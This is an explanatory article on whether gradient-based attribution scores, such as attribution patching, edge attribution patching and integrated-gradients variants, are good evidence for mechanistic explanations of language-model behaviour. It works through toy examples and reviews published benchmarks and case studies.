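# Gradient-based attribution as evidence for mechanistic explanations of model behaviour

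## What gradient attributions measure and what mechanistic explanations claim

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts and the connections between them. Most of the work is on language models, which take some text and score every possible next word. In a typical explanation, one part of the model detects a repeated name, and its output makes a later part favour the other name.

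The direct way to test such a description is to change one part at a time and measure how the output changes. With thousands or millions of parts, that takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use gradient-based attribution instead. A gradient measures how steeply an output rises or falls as some internal number changes. The software that trains neural networks can compute the gradients for every internal number in one sweep, called the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward once. A part's gradient attribution is a score equal to its gradient multiplied by either its activation (the value it takes on a given input) or the change in that activation between two inputs.

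Papers then cite these scores as evidence for explanations. Researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is, partly because papers can cite the same score for claims of very different strength.

### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all of these models are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token's position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model widely used in interpretability research, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block consists of several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones. Each head computes a query at the current position and a key at each earlier one. The match between query and key sets how much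 weight an earlier position gets, and the head moves a third vector, the value, from each position according to its weight. The MLP block works on each position separately and consists of neurons, each a single number produced by a simple nonlinear function.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

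x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The running total x is the residual stream, a picture that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, the stream is the token's starting vector plus the output of every head and MLP so far. A late head therefore receives a sum in which each earlier head has its own term, so it makes sense to talk about a connection between two heads several layers apart. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block and makes the decomposition slightly less clean than it looks.

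A component is any internal part of a model that a researcher can score, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole MLP. Researchers also construct two kinds of component that the architecture doesn't define. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, some researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network, to rewrite activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Others split the weights into simpler pieces called parameter subcomponents.

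### The metric, ablation and activation patching

A language model outputs tens of thousands of numbers, one score (a logit) for each token in its vocabulary. To study what mattered for the output, a researcher first has to reduce these scores to a single number, the metric. *Attribution Patching*, Nanda's write-up introducing the main technique discussed below, uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

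Many parts of the model only establish that a name should come next. They raise the logits of both names equally, so taking the difference cancels their effect. The difference can still include irrelevant effects. John is a more common token than Mary, and Nanda found that a fixed bias favours John by about 1 point, against a total logit difference of about 3. Averaging over prompts with the names swapped removes the effect of this bias.

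The simplest experiment is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and measuring how the metric changes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats earlier advice against using zeros, because a zero may lie outside the range the model normally produces, and the model may then break even if the component was unimportant.

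Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement from a real run. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in one detail. Nanda's clean prompt is the one above, and his corrupted prompt has Mary giving the bag, so the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores all its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt with one activation overwritten by its stored clean value. If the metric shifts from "John" towards "Mary", that activation carried information that separates the two prompts. Nanda did this for the residual stream at every layer and position. In the early layers, patching changed the metric only at the position of the second subject (the name just before "gave"). Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final position, where the model produces its answer.

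Researchers also patch activations from the corrupted run into the clean run. The two directions can give different results, so a patching result is hard to interpret without knowing its direction. If a behaviour needs only one of two components, A or B, then restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back, which makes both look important. Corrupting just one of them in the clean run has no effect, which makes both look unimportant. If the behaviour needs both components, the results reverse, because restoring one is not enough and corrupting one breaks the behaviour.

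### From patching to gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. Nanda estimates that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, takes about 30,000 times as much computation as the gradient method, which he calls attribution patching.

The derivation is short. Let a be the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, let a + d be its activation in the other run, and let M be the metric as a function of this one activation, with everything downstream free to respond. The true effect of the patch is

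M(a + d) − M(a).

For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem expands the first term around a:

M(a + d) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · d + ½ dᵀH d + smaller terms.

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add them up", and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which records how the slopes themselves change. Subtract M(a), keep only the first-order term, and the estimate is

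∇M(a) · d.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of this approximation as the terms it omits, the Hessian term plus a remainder. A later section discusses how large the error gets in real models. Two forward passes give d for every component and one backward pass gives every gradient, so scoring the whole model takes three passes. A variant needs no second prompt because it sets the replacement to zero. Then d = −a, and the score is the gradient times the activation, up to a sign.

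The two quantities agree in a toy model whose residual stream has two numbers. Components A and B each add a pair of numbers to the stream. Component C then outputs the first number of the stream and component D outputs the sum of both, except that each outputs zero if its result would be negative. The metric is M = 3C − D. In the corrupted run, A adds (1, 0) and B adds (0, 1), so the stream is (1, 1), C = 1, D = 2 and M = 1. In the clean run, A adds (3, 1) instead.

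Patching A's clean output into the corrupted run changes the stream to (3, 2), so C = 3, D = 5 and M = 4. The true effect is 3. Raising the first number of the stream by one raises both C and D by one, which changes M by 3 − 1 = 2. Raising the second number by one raises only D, which changes M by −1. The gradient is therefore (2, −1). The patch changes the stream by d = (2, 1), so the estimated effect is the dot product, 4 − 1 = 3. The estimate matches the true effect because C and D stay positive throughout, where they are linear. If the patch had pushed either of them below zero, the estimate would not have accounted for the change in slope.

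Integrated gradients is a remedy for functions that bend between the two activations. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed it for scoring a network's inputs, and their example is a ramp: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. Move x from 0 to 2 and the output rises by 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so a score based on it gives x no credit at all. Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one end with the average gradient along the straight line between the ends:

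d · ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + t d) dt.

On the ramp, the slope is 1 for half of the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues call the general property completeness, meaning that the scores of all the inputs add up to the full difference in output between the two ends. So if one moves a single component's activation along the line and lets everything downstream respond, the method returns the true patching effect, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps.

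### Edges and the attribution table

So far each score belongs to one component. An explanation that says one head feeds another needs scores for the connections between components, or edges. To patch an edge, researchers replace the source's term only in the sum that the target receives. Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Patching them all takes one forward pass per edge, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, while the gradient version needs a small constant number of passes in total.

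Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the first-order estimate to every edge in a model and named the method edge attribution patching. The score of an edge is

(change in the source's output) · (gradient of the metric at the target's input).

The gradient must flow only through the target. Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the residual stream that feeds only the target, and taking the derivative with respect to that copy.

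In the toy model the gradient at C's input is (3, 0), since C responds only to the first number and M contains 3C. At D's input it is (−1, −1). A's output changes by (2, 1) between the runs. Let B's change too, from (0, 1) to (0, 2), a change of (0, 1). Four dot products give the attribution table, with sources as rows and targets as columns:

| | C | D | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −3 | 3 |
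| B | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Each entry matches the effect of actually patching that edge. For example, if only C receives A's new output, C goes from 1 to 3 while D stays at 2, and M rises from 1 to 7. The row total for A is the effect of patching A itself, because in this model A affects the metric only through C and D. The entries under C sum to 6, which is what C contributes to M when both sources change. This agrees with Nanda's claim that the path scores into a component should sum to that component's own score.

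For a real model, the table can be computed with one matrix multiplication. The sources' changes are the rows of one matrix, the targets' input gradients are the rows of another, and the table is the first matrix times the transpose of the second. Nanda plotted the result for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, splitting each target head into its query, key and value inputs. Most entries were close to zero. The largest positive and negative entries included some of the connections that earlier researchers had found by hand.

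How people condense such a table affects what they conclude from it. *Beyond Patching* describes summing the absolute scores of all the edges that touch a component. For A, this gives 9, while the signed total is 3. The same issue arises when averaging over prompts, so Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take absolute values first. Otherwise, a component that helps on some prompts and hurts on others could average out near zero.

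In one common variant, Hanna and colleagues put integrated gradients into the edge score by averaging the target's gradient over a few runs (they use five) on blends of the two prompts' token vectors. Activations throughout the model change together along that path, so the method loses the exactness it has when a single component is moved on its own. It does work for some metrics on which the plain gradient is useless, such as KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the unpatched model's. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and the plain method gives every edge a score of zero. Another common variant replaces the metric with the target's own activation, so the score estimates how much the source contributes to the target, regardless of any effect on the output.

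### Two meanings of "interaction"

In the toy table, A's scores are larger in magnitude than B's in both columns, partly because A's output changed more. This is a row effect, the part of a score that comes from the source alone, regardless of the target. A column effect is the part that comes from the target alone. For example, a target with a steep gradient at its input gets large scores from nearly everything upstream. The pair-specific effect is what remains after accounting for both, using methods described in a later section. The toy table has one, because A's score is 9 higher at C than at D, while B's is only 1 higher. If each score were just the sum of a row effect and a column effect, these two differences would be equal.

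People call this an interaction between A and C. They also use "interaction" for non-additive interaction, which is the effect of changing two components together minus the sum of their separate effects. This is zero in the toy model. Changing A and B together makes the stream (3, 3), so C = 3, D = 6 and M = 3. M rises by 2, which is the sum of the separate effects, 3 and −1. A table can therefore contain clear pair-specific effects in a model with no non-additive interactions.

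Gradient attributions can also be zero for activations that affect the metric. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations, M = p × q, and both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. Patching either clean value into the corrupted run changes nothing, but patching both raises M by 1. The gradients at (0, 0) are zero, so both attributions are zero even though the non-additive interaction between p and q produces the whole effect. Attention behaves similarly because it multiplies queries by keys. Nanda gives the example of a head that attends to the non-repeated name, which depends on both query-side information about which name came twice and key-side information about where each name is.

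Zhang and Wang write the joint term as dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ contains the second derivatives that mix component i with component j. The work needed to compute it for all pairs grows with the square of the number of components. A first-order score has no such term, so for components in the same layer, the estimate for a group is always the sum of its members' scores.

### Four claims of rising strength

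A paper might use a large edge score from one head to another to support any of four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the output is sensitive to the component, meaning that changing the component's activation changes the metric. A non-zero gradient shows this directly, at least for small changes around the inputs tested, but the ramp example showed that a zero gradient does not rule it out. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about whole components, whose scores are small where the gradient is close to zero, however much the activation matters. Zhang and colleagues describe gradients as "a *local* proxy, not causal necessity" and expect researchers to follow them up with interventions.

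A stronger claim gives an amount, such as that replacing this component's activation would lower the logit difference by 1.2. The evidence for it comes from making the replacement and measuring the change. The number is meaningful only if the claim specifies the metric, the prompts, the direction of the patch and the source of the replacement value. Kramár and colleagues include these choices in their definition of a component's contribution, which is the size of the average change over a stated distribution of prompt pairs. An attribution score can estimate this amount, but it can replace the measurement only if someone has checked that the two agree.

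The next claim is that this source acts on this target in particular. Patching the edge is necessary to support this claim but not sufficient, since the edge might carry a large effect only because the source changes a great deal and affects everything after it. The claim therefore also requires comparing the same source with other targets, and the same target with other sources. It must also account for shared directions. Many components may add to, or respond to, the same direction in activation space, and then dozens of pairs will score highly because of that one direction. "Head X feeds head Y" would be true of such a pair but not very informative, because it would also be true of many others.

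The strongest claim is that the scored parts are how the model computes the behaviour. Nanda's own patching result shows how far the evidence can fall short of this claim. The patches showed that information about the second subject moves to the final position around layers 7 and 8, but not what the model does with it. The heads in those layers might carry the result of an earlier check that the name is a repeat, or they might carry only the name, with the check happening at the final position. Nanda points out that the patching data are consistent with both explanations.

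Researchers usually state a claim of this kind as a circuit, a subset of components and edges said to carry out the behaviour, and the standard test is faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but feed corrupted activations along every edge outside the circuit. Faithfulness is (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the resulting metric, b is the full model's value on clean prompts and b′ is its value on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. They looked for circuits with 1 to 2 per cent of the edges that recover at least 85 per cent of the performance. Because this test changes thousands of edges together, good scores for single components do not guarantee high faithfulness. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), whose method improves those single-component scores, explicitly warns of this.

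*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns that an intervention may produce the expected output while bypassing the computation that the untouched model performs. For example, adding a vector that boosts "Mary" just before the output would change the answer even in a model that never produces that vector by itself. A claim about a mechanism therefore needs evidence that the proposed route is active without an intervention.

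*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Activation patching and ablation belong on the intervention rung. The ladder helps less with the upper claims on this list, because claims about an effect size and about a specific connection both rest on interventions and differ in the comparisons made alongside them. *Position* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers and asks researchers to disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experimental result would settle the causal claim they draw from it.

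A null comparison, which repeats the same analysis where the claimed mechanism is absent, is also useful evidence for both of the upper claims. For the John and Mary circuit, that could mean using prompts in which no name repeats. If the supposed connection scores as highly on those prompts, the original score was no evidence that the connection handles repeated names.

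## The case for gradient attributions as estimates of causal effects

The best argument for gradient attributions is that anyone can check one by running the patch whose effect it predicts. A researcher who has checked a few dozen scores of one kind and found them accurate has some reason to trust the thousands of others that nobody will check.

The case for gradient attributions is empirical. It depends on which components' causal effects they predict correctly, and on whether circuits built from the attribution scores behave like the model.

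### Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small

Nanda compared attribution patching with activation patching on the John and Mary task, known as indirect object identification. The task suits a comparison because Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already worked out a circuit for it by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In that circuit, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the final position, where it steers the name mover heads away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the other name into the output.

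Nanda plotted the estimated effects against the real ones. The estimates were good for the heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole attention layers and of MLP layers after the first. They were bad for the first MLP and for the residual stream. Splitting each head's score by position gave similar results.

He explains the poor estimates for the residual stream by the size of the change. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and because layer normalisation rescales the whole stream, what matters is the size of the change relative to the stream. One head's output is usually a small part of the stream, whereas replacing the stream itself is a large change.

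For example, suppose the stream has two numbers and the model divides it by its length, a simplified form of layer normalisation. The metric M is the second number minus the first after this division. The corrupted stream is (1, 0), so M = −1. The clean stream is (0, 1), so M = 1, and patching in the clean stream raises the metric by 2. The gradient at (1, 0) is (0, 1). Its first component is zero because changing the stream's length without changing its direction doesn't affect the result of the division. The patch changes the stream by (−1, 1), so the estimate is 1, half the true effect. The estimate is much more accurate for a small patch. If patching a head adds only (0, 0.1) to the corrupted stream, the metric rises by about 0.104 and the estimate is 0.1.

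Nanda expected the estimates for patches to the residual stream near the final layer to be almost exact, because so little computation remains after that point, and was surprised that layer normalisation made them inaccurate. One remedy is to treat the vector's length as a constant when taking the gradient, which gives an estimate of exactly 2 in the example. This is reasonable if the model doesn't use the normalisation to compute anything, but Nanda leaves open whether it does.

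Gradient attributions fail for the first MLP for a different reason. In GPT-2 small, this MLP seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, so later layers use its output instead of the token embedding itself. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, and the points on a line between the representations of two tokens need not represent anything meaningful.

Nanda also found that attribution patching overestimates the effect of patching the backup heads. When a researcher ablates a name mover, these heads change their attention patterns and take over its function. Over the full step from corrupted to clean, their adjustments roughly cancel out, so a real patch shows little effect. But the function is highly nonlinear in between, and the slope at the starting point can be steep, so attribution patching flags the backup heads as important. Nanda partly welcomes this, because someone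 searching for a circuit would like to know about the backup heads, and checking a false positive takes only one extra patch.

He argues that the gradient method mostly fails where activation patching also fails, such as when a behaviour needs two inputs to change at once. This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't cover the method's two clearest failures in his own work. Activation patching works well on the residual stream, and he used it to locate the movement of information around layers 7 and 8.

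The approximation should be even better for connections between heads, because changing one path alters less than changing a head's entire output. Nanda examined the edges of a few heads with known roles. For one S-inhibition head in layer 8, the strong inputs all came through its value, from two induction heads (which continue repeated text) and a head that detects duplicate tokens. Its own strong effects were on the queries of the name movers. This matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. But Nanda compared the attributions with that published circuit, not with the results of patching each edge, so the match is better evidence that the method picks the right edges than that its scores are the right size.

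### Edge attribution patching and the ACDC search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC, the slower way to find a circuit automatically, in 2023. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time. If patching an edge hardly changes the metric, ACDC removes that edge permanently, so each test runs on a model without the edges removed so far.

Syed and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which scores every edge once with the gradient and prunes the edges with the lowest scores. They compared it with other methods, including ACDC, by measuring how well each recovered known circuits. For each method, they varied the pruning cut-off and plotted the share of the circuit's edges that were kept against the share of other edges that were wrongly kept. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking of edges and 0.5 for a random one. Averaged over their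 tasks, edge attribution patching had the largest area.

The gradient method only approximates patching, yet it beat ACDC, which really patches. The gradient estimates the effect of each edge in the full model, whereas whether ACDC keeps an edge depends on which edges it removed earlier. The test also rewards agreement with circuits that people had identified, which might be incomplete. So the result was good evidence that a fast ranking could replace a slow search, but it did not show that the individual scores were accurate or that the resulting circuits could do the task.

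### Why overlap is not faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuits could do the task. They scored the edges of GPT-2 small with edge attribution patching (EAP), with their own version that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG), and with activation patching. Activation patching shows how well the gradient methods would do without approximation error. They built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from each set of scores, and went up to 2,000 edges where none of those circuits was faithful. They chose the edges with a greedy search, which gave better circuits than taking the edges with the largest scores, and then removed any component left without inputs or outputs.

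The six tasks gave quite different results:

| Task | What the model must do | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Continue with "Mary", not "John" | Patching soon passes 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at 0.6 |
| Gender bias | Follow "The nurse said that" with a pronoun | Both gradient methods trail patching up to 500 edges, but still pass 0.8 |
| Greater-than | End a war that began in 1741 in a later year | EAP-IG beats EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
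| Capital–country | Continue "Tirana, the capital of" | EAP-IG beats EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | Follow "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy | Continue "diamonds, and other" with "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful; EAP is halfway |

The subject–verb result shows how one bad score can ruin a circuit. EAP was the only method that did not give a high score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which the circuit needs to work. It also selected many heads without selecting any of their inputs, so at 100 and 200 edges the clean-up step removed the entire circuit. Nanda's estimates were also least accurate for the first MLP.

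On the indirect-object task, the gradient methods did worse than real patching when the metric was the logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence beat both circuits built from real patching scores. Hanna and colleagues are suspicious of this result because the circuit may have reached full performance by leaving out heads that push against the right answer. In that case, it would match the model's score without reproducing the model's computation.

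The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG outperforms plain EAP because its estimates are closer to the true effects. Its scores correlate better with the patching scores, above 0.8 on every task. But its total error is not consistently smaller, and the difference between the two methods is tiny relative to the errors themselves. Over the full set of edges, plain EAP produces a ranking closer to that of patching. EAP-IG does better among roughly the top 50 edges, which determine whether a small circuit works. The success of these circuits is therefore a reason to trust the top of the ranking, but much weaker evidence that any particular score is accurate.

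In the same paper, Hanna and colleagues explain why overlap with a known circuit is a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness. For each pair of tasks, they measured the overlap between the two circuits, defined as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. They then ran each circuit on the other's task. Across all pairs, overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), but much of that correlation comes from the easy cases, where two circuits share almost nothing or almost everything.

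Intermediate overlap predicted little about faithfulness across tasks. The capital–country and hypernymy circuits had an overlap of 0.58, but the hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital–country task, while the capital–country circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. Part of the reason is that the hypernymy circuit is much larger and can perform more tasks. The other part is that overlap counts every component equally, even though a circuit without the one edge into the first MLP may not work at all.

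EAP-IG replaced plain EAP as the usual gradient method for finding circuits, and researchers still used it in 2026. Newer methods that correct the gradient now score higher than EAP-IG on the main benchmark. Much of the work on circuits has also moved from heads and MLPs to learned features.

### Sparse feature circuits

A single head can do several unrelated jobs, so a circuit of heads may be faithful and still hard to understand. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed building circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders. The researchers rewrote the model's activations as combinations of features, scored each feature with attribution patching or a form of integrated gradients, and kept the features and connections that scored above a threshold. Because an autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, they included the reconstruction error as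 a component with its own score, so that the analysis covered all of the model's computation.

Speed matters more for features than for heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and patching all of them is easy. An autoencoder may supply tens of thousands of features for a single layer, which is too many to patch individually on every prompt. The integrated-gradients method that Marks and colleagues used blends a component's own outputs from the two runs, whereas EAP-IG blends the token vectors. Their method is slower because the compute it needs grows with the number of layers. Hanna and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well.

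Marks and colleagues also applied the scores to a practical problem. A classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies had learned to use gender as a shortcut. They ranked its features by attribution, had a person pick out those that seemed to concern gender, and ablated them. The classifier then relied less on gender, so the intervention had the effect the scores predicted. However, it tested a group of features that a person had also vetted, so it doesn't show how accurate each score was.

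### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

A more radical answer to approximation error is to change the model until the error disappears. Nanda suggested part of this in his post. Hold every attention pattern fixed at the values it had on the prompt, and each head becomes a linear function of what it reads. Leaving out constant terms, its output at position i is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W xⱼ,

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, W is a fixed matrix and xⱼ is the head's input at position j. With the weights fixed, doubling xⱼ doubles its term, so a gradient gives the exact effect of any change in the inputs.

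Anthropic researchers built their attribution graphs on this idea in 2025, in work that includes *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation, and replace the MLPs with transcoders, networks of sparse features trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from the same inputs. A fixed error term corrects whatever the transcoders get wrong, so the resulting model has the same activations and output as the original on that one prompt.

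Every route from one feature to the next is now linear. The total input that feature t receives, before its own nonlinearity, is

Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ + fixed terms,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, or of a token's starting vector, and wₛₜ adds up all the direct routes from s to t. The score of the edge is aₛwₛₜ, which is a gradient times an activation. Because the total is linear in the activations, the second derivatives are zero and the Taylor series stops after its first term. The scores of the edges into a feature therefore add up exactly to its input, apart from the fixed terms.

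This exactness follows from how the researchers built the stand-in, so it is not by itself evidence about the original model. The attributions do correctly show where a feature's input came from on this prompt, if the transcoder features are a fair description of the MLPs and we take the attention pattern as given.

Treating the attention pattern as fixed can leave out large causal effects. Suppose a head gives an earlier position the weight α = 1/(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the match between query and key, and moves a value v from that position, so its output is αv. On the prompt, q = 0 and v = 2, so α is 0.5 and the output is 1. With α frozen, v gets the whole credit of 1 and q gets none. Setting v to zero brings the output to 0 in both the original model and the stand-in with frozen attention, as the score implies. But raising q to 2 increases the original's output to about 1.76, while the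 stand-in's stays at 1.

The John and Mary circuit is an example. The S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, which changes where the name movers attend. Freezing attention removes this route, so the resulting graph could correctly trace the answer back to the token "Mary" through the name movers but omit the step that made the model choose Mary over John.

The gradient is accurate in the stand-in, but the original model may not respond to changes in the same way. The evidence on this comes from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers suppress or amplify features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph implies.

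### Benchmarks with known or agreed answers

Hanna and colleagues point out that the hand-made circuits used to judge attribution methods may be unreliable, and a method that finds a real edge that people overlooked would be scored as wrong. *InterpBench*, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues released in 2024, avoids this problem by using small transformers with circuits chosen in advance. The developers write down a circuit for a simple task and train a transformer to implement it. During training they swap activations between inputs. Swapping the activations of one part of the transformer must have the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the written circuit, and swapping those of any part outside the circuit must have no effect. When they test a method, they can then score its answer for each edge as right or wrong.

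The drawback is that these models are probably tidier than most ordinary ones. They were trained so that everything outside the circuit would be irrelevant, which makes them an easier test of a method than a normal language model would be.

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released in 2025, mostly uses ordinary models. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, on models from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Because the true edges in these models are unknown, the benchmark builds circuits of several sizes from a method's scores and measures the faithfulness of each circuit. The track also includes an InterpBench model, whose true edges are known.

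MIB summarises the results with two numbers: the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, where higher is better, and the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, where zero is best. A circuit that outperforms the full model improves the first number but worsens the second, so the two together separate circuits that only get good answers from circuits that reproduce the model. The hypernymy result is suspicious because of this distinction.

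In the original 2025 comparison, EAP-IG was among the strongest methods, along with methods that learn which edges to keep by optimisation. Corrected gradient methods have since overtaken it. Gradient methods therefore have a good record for an approximation, across several tasks and models much larger than GPT-2 small. But MIB measures how well a method chooses edges. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would produce the same circuits, so a high rank on MIB can't support a claim that patching a particular head would change the logit difference by 1.2.

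### Two case studies

These methods don't always reproduce the benchmark result on new behaviours. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why language models make mistakes with closing parentheses. A typical prompt contains something like "print(str(str(454", and the model has to produce the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. They wanted a circuit for each number, but edge attribution patching and similar approximations did not give reasonably faithful ones. They used activation patching instead and searched only for attention heads, leaving every MLP layer in the circuit.

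This is a real failure on a simple task, but its significance is hard to judge. Rai and colleagues describe the attempt as a preliminary exploration and give no scores, so the circuits may have fallen short by a little or a lot. They also set a high threshold, an average faithfulness of 0.9, and computed faithfulness from the logit of the correct token relative to the largest logit, which is not the measure that Hanna and colleagues used. However, keeping all the MLPs makes the threshold easier to reach.

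Their main findings suggest one possible cause. The models don't seem to have a single mechanism for the task. Many heads and neurons independently promote the right answer, and most of them also promote wrong ones. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two separate sets of four heads was enough to bring accuracy to about 100 per cent. When so many parts can promote the right answer, each has a small effect on its own, and small errors in the estimates could easily change the ranking. Rai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

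The other study allows a much closer comparison. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the parts of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 36-layer model, that determine its choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In a typical prompt, the options are 20,000 dollars in 6 months or 500,000 dollars in 10 years, and the model has to pick the better one over a stated period, such as 8 months. They ran activation patching on 71 pairs of these prompts, then ran EAP-IG on the same kind of prompts so that any difference would come from the method and not the wording.

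The two methods identified many of the same components, including attention in layers 21 to 24 and the MLPs in layers 31 and 35. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that this agreement validates both methods. The match on specific layers is fairly convincing. They also claim more broadly that four methods converge on layers 17 to 35, but this is weaker evidence because that range covers more than half of the model.

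On a separate set of shorter prompts, gradient scores were spread so thinly that Rios-Sialer and colleagues call identifying single components unreliable. They used the scores there only to narrow the search.

On the matched prompts, the gradient scores also disagree with real patching in one direction, which the paper's summary does not mention. When clean activations are patched into the corrupted run, the gradient scores for attention are high in layers 20 to 24, much as patching would suggest. When corrupted activations are patched into the clean run, the gradient scores for attention are close to zero in every layer, and the MLP in layer 31 has the largest estimated effect outside the residual stream. Real patching in that direction gave the attention output of layer 24 a disruption score of about 0.56, and no other component scored above 0.5.

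Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe attention in layers 19 to 24 as able to restore the preference without being essential to it, based on the gradients, but their patching results lead them to describe attention in layers 21 and 24 as more necessary than sufficient. Someone who had only the gradient scores would have found the right attention layers but wrongly concluded that the model doesn't need them.

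## The case that attributions show where to test but do not explain

Some researchers use gradient attributions only to decide which components to patch, and treat the patching results as the evidence. Errors in the scores then matter less, because researchers replace each score they check with a measured effect. But an important component can score so low that nobody patches it, as could have happened with the attention in layer 24 of the Qwen3 model. Kramár and colleagues designed a procedure that tries to deal with both kinds of error.

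### Ranking first, then patching

On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron separately at each position. Patching each one separately would take about 2.7 billion forward passes. Kramár and colleagues instead score every component with attribution patching, then patch the components in order of score magnitude, largest first, a step they call verification.

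When a method overestimates a component's effect, a researcher wastes one forward pass testing it, but an underestimate can waste far more. If the component with the third-largest true effect is ranked 50,000th, a researcher has to patch 50,000 components to find it. Kramár and colleagues therefore judged each method by how many forward passes a researcher must run, following its ranking, to patch all of the components with the largest true effects.

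They ran this comparison on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including methods that patch components in groups. It did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text, so its success doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts. A corrected version, AtP*, fixes two common causes of underestimates (described in the next section) and usually did better. The remaining underestimates affected a small minority of the top components.

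These results concern only the order of the list. Kramár and colleagues did not check whether the scores matched the size of the true effects, and they did not count overestimates, because verification would correct both kinds of error.

### Bounding what the ranking missed

Verification can't show that nothing important is further down the list. To check this, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components that they have not verified. Each component enters a subset with a fixed probability p. They patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric. After many subsets, the estimated effect of a component is

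(average change over subsets that contain it) − (average change over subsets that don't).

Suppose A has an effect of 2, B has an effect of 1, and a subset includes each with probability p = ½. Subsets with A change the metric by 2.5 on average, because half of them also contain B. Subsets without A change it by 0.5 on average. The difference is 2, which is A's effect. Every forward pass contributes to the estimate for every component, which keeps the amount of compute manageable.

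A statistical test then turns the estimates into a bound. Tests usually start by assuming that an effect is zero and ask whether the data rule that out. Kramár and colleagues start by assuming that the effect is at least some size θ. If D is the estimated effect and s is its standard error, the test statistic is

(θ − |D|) / s,

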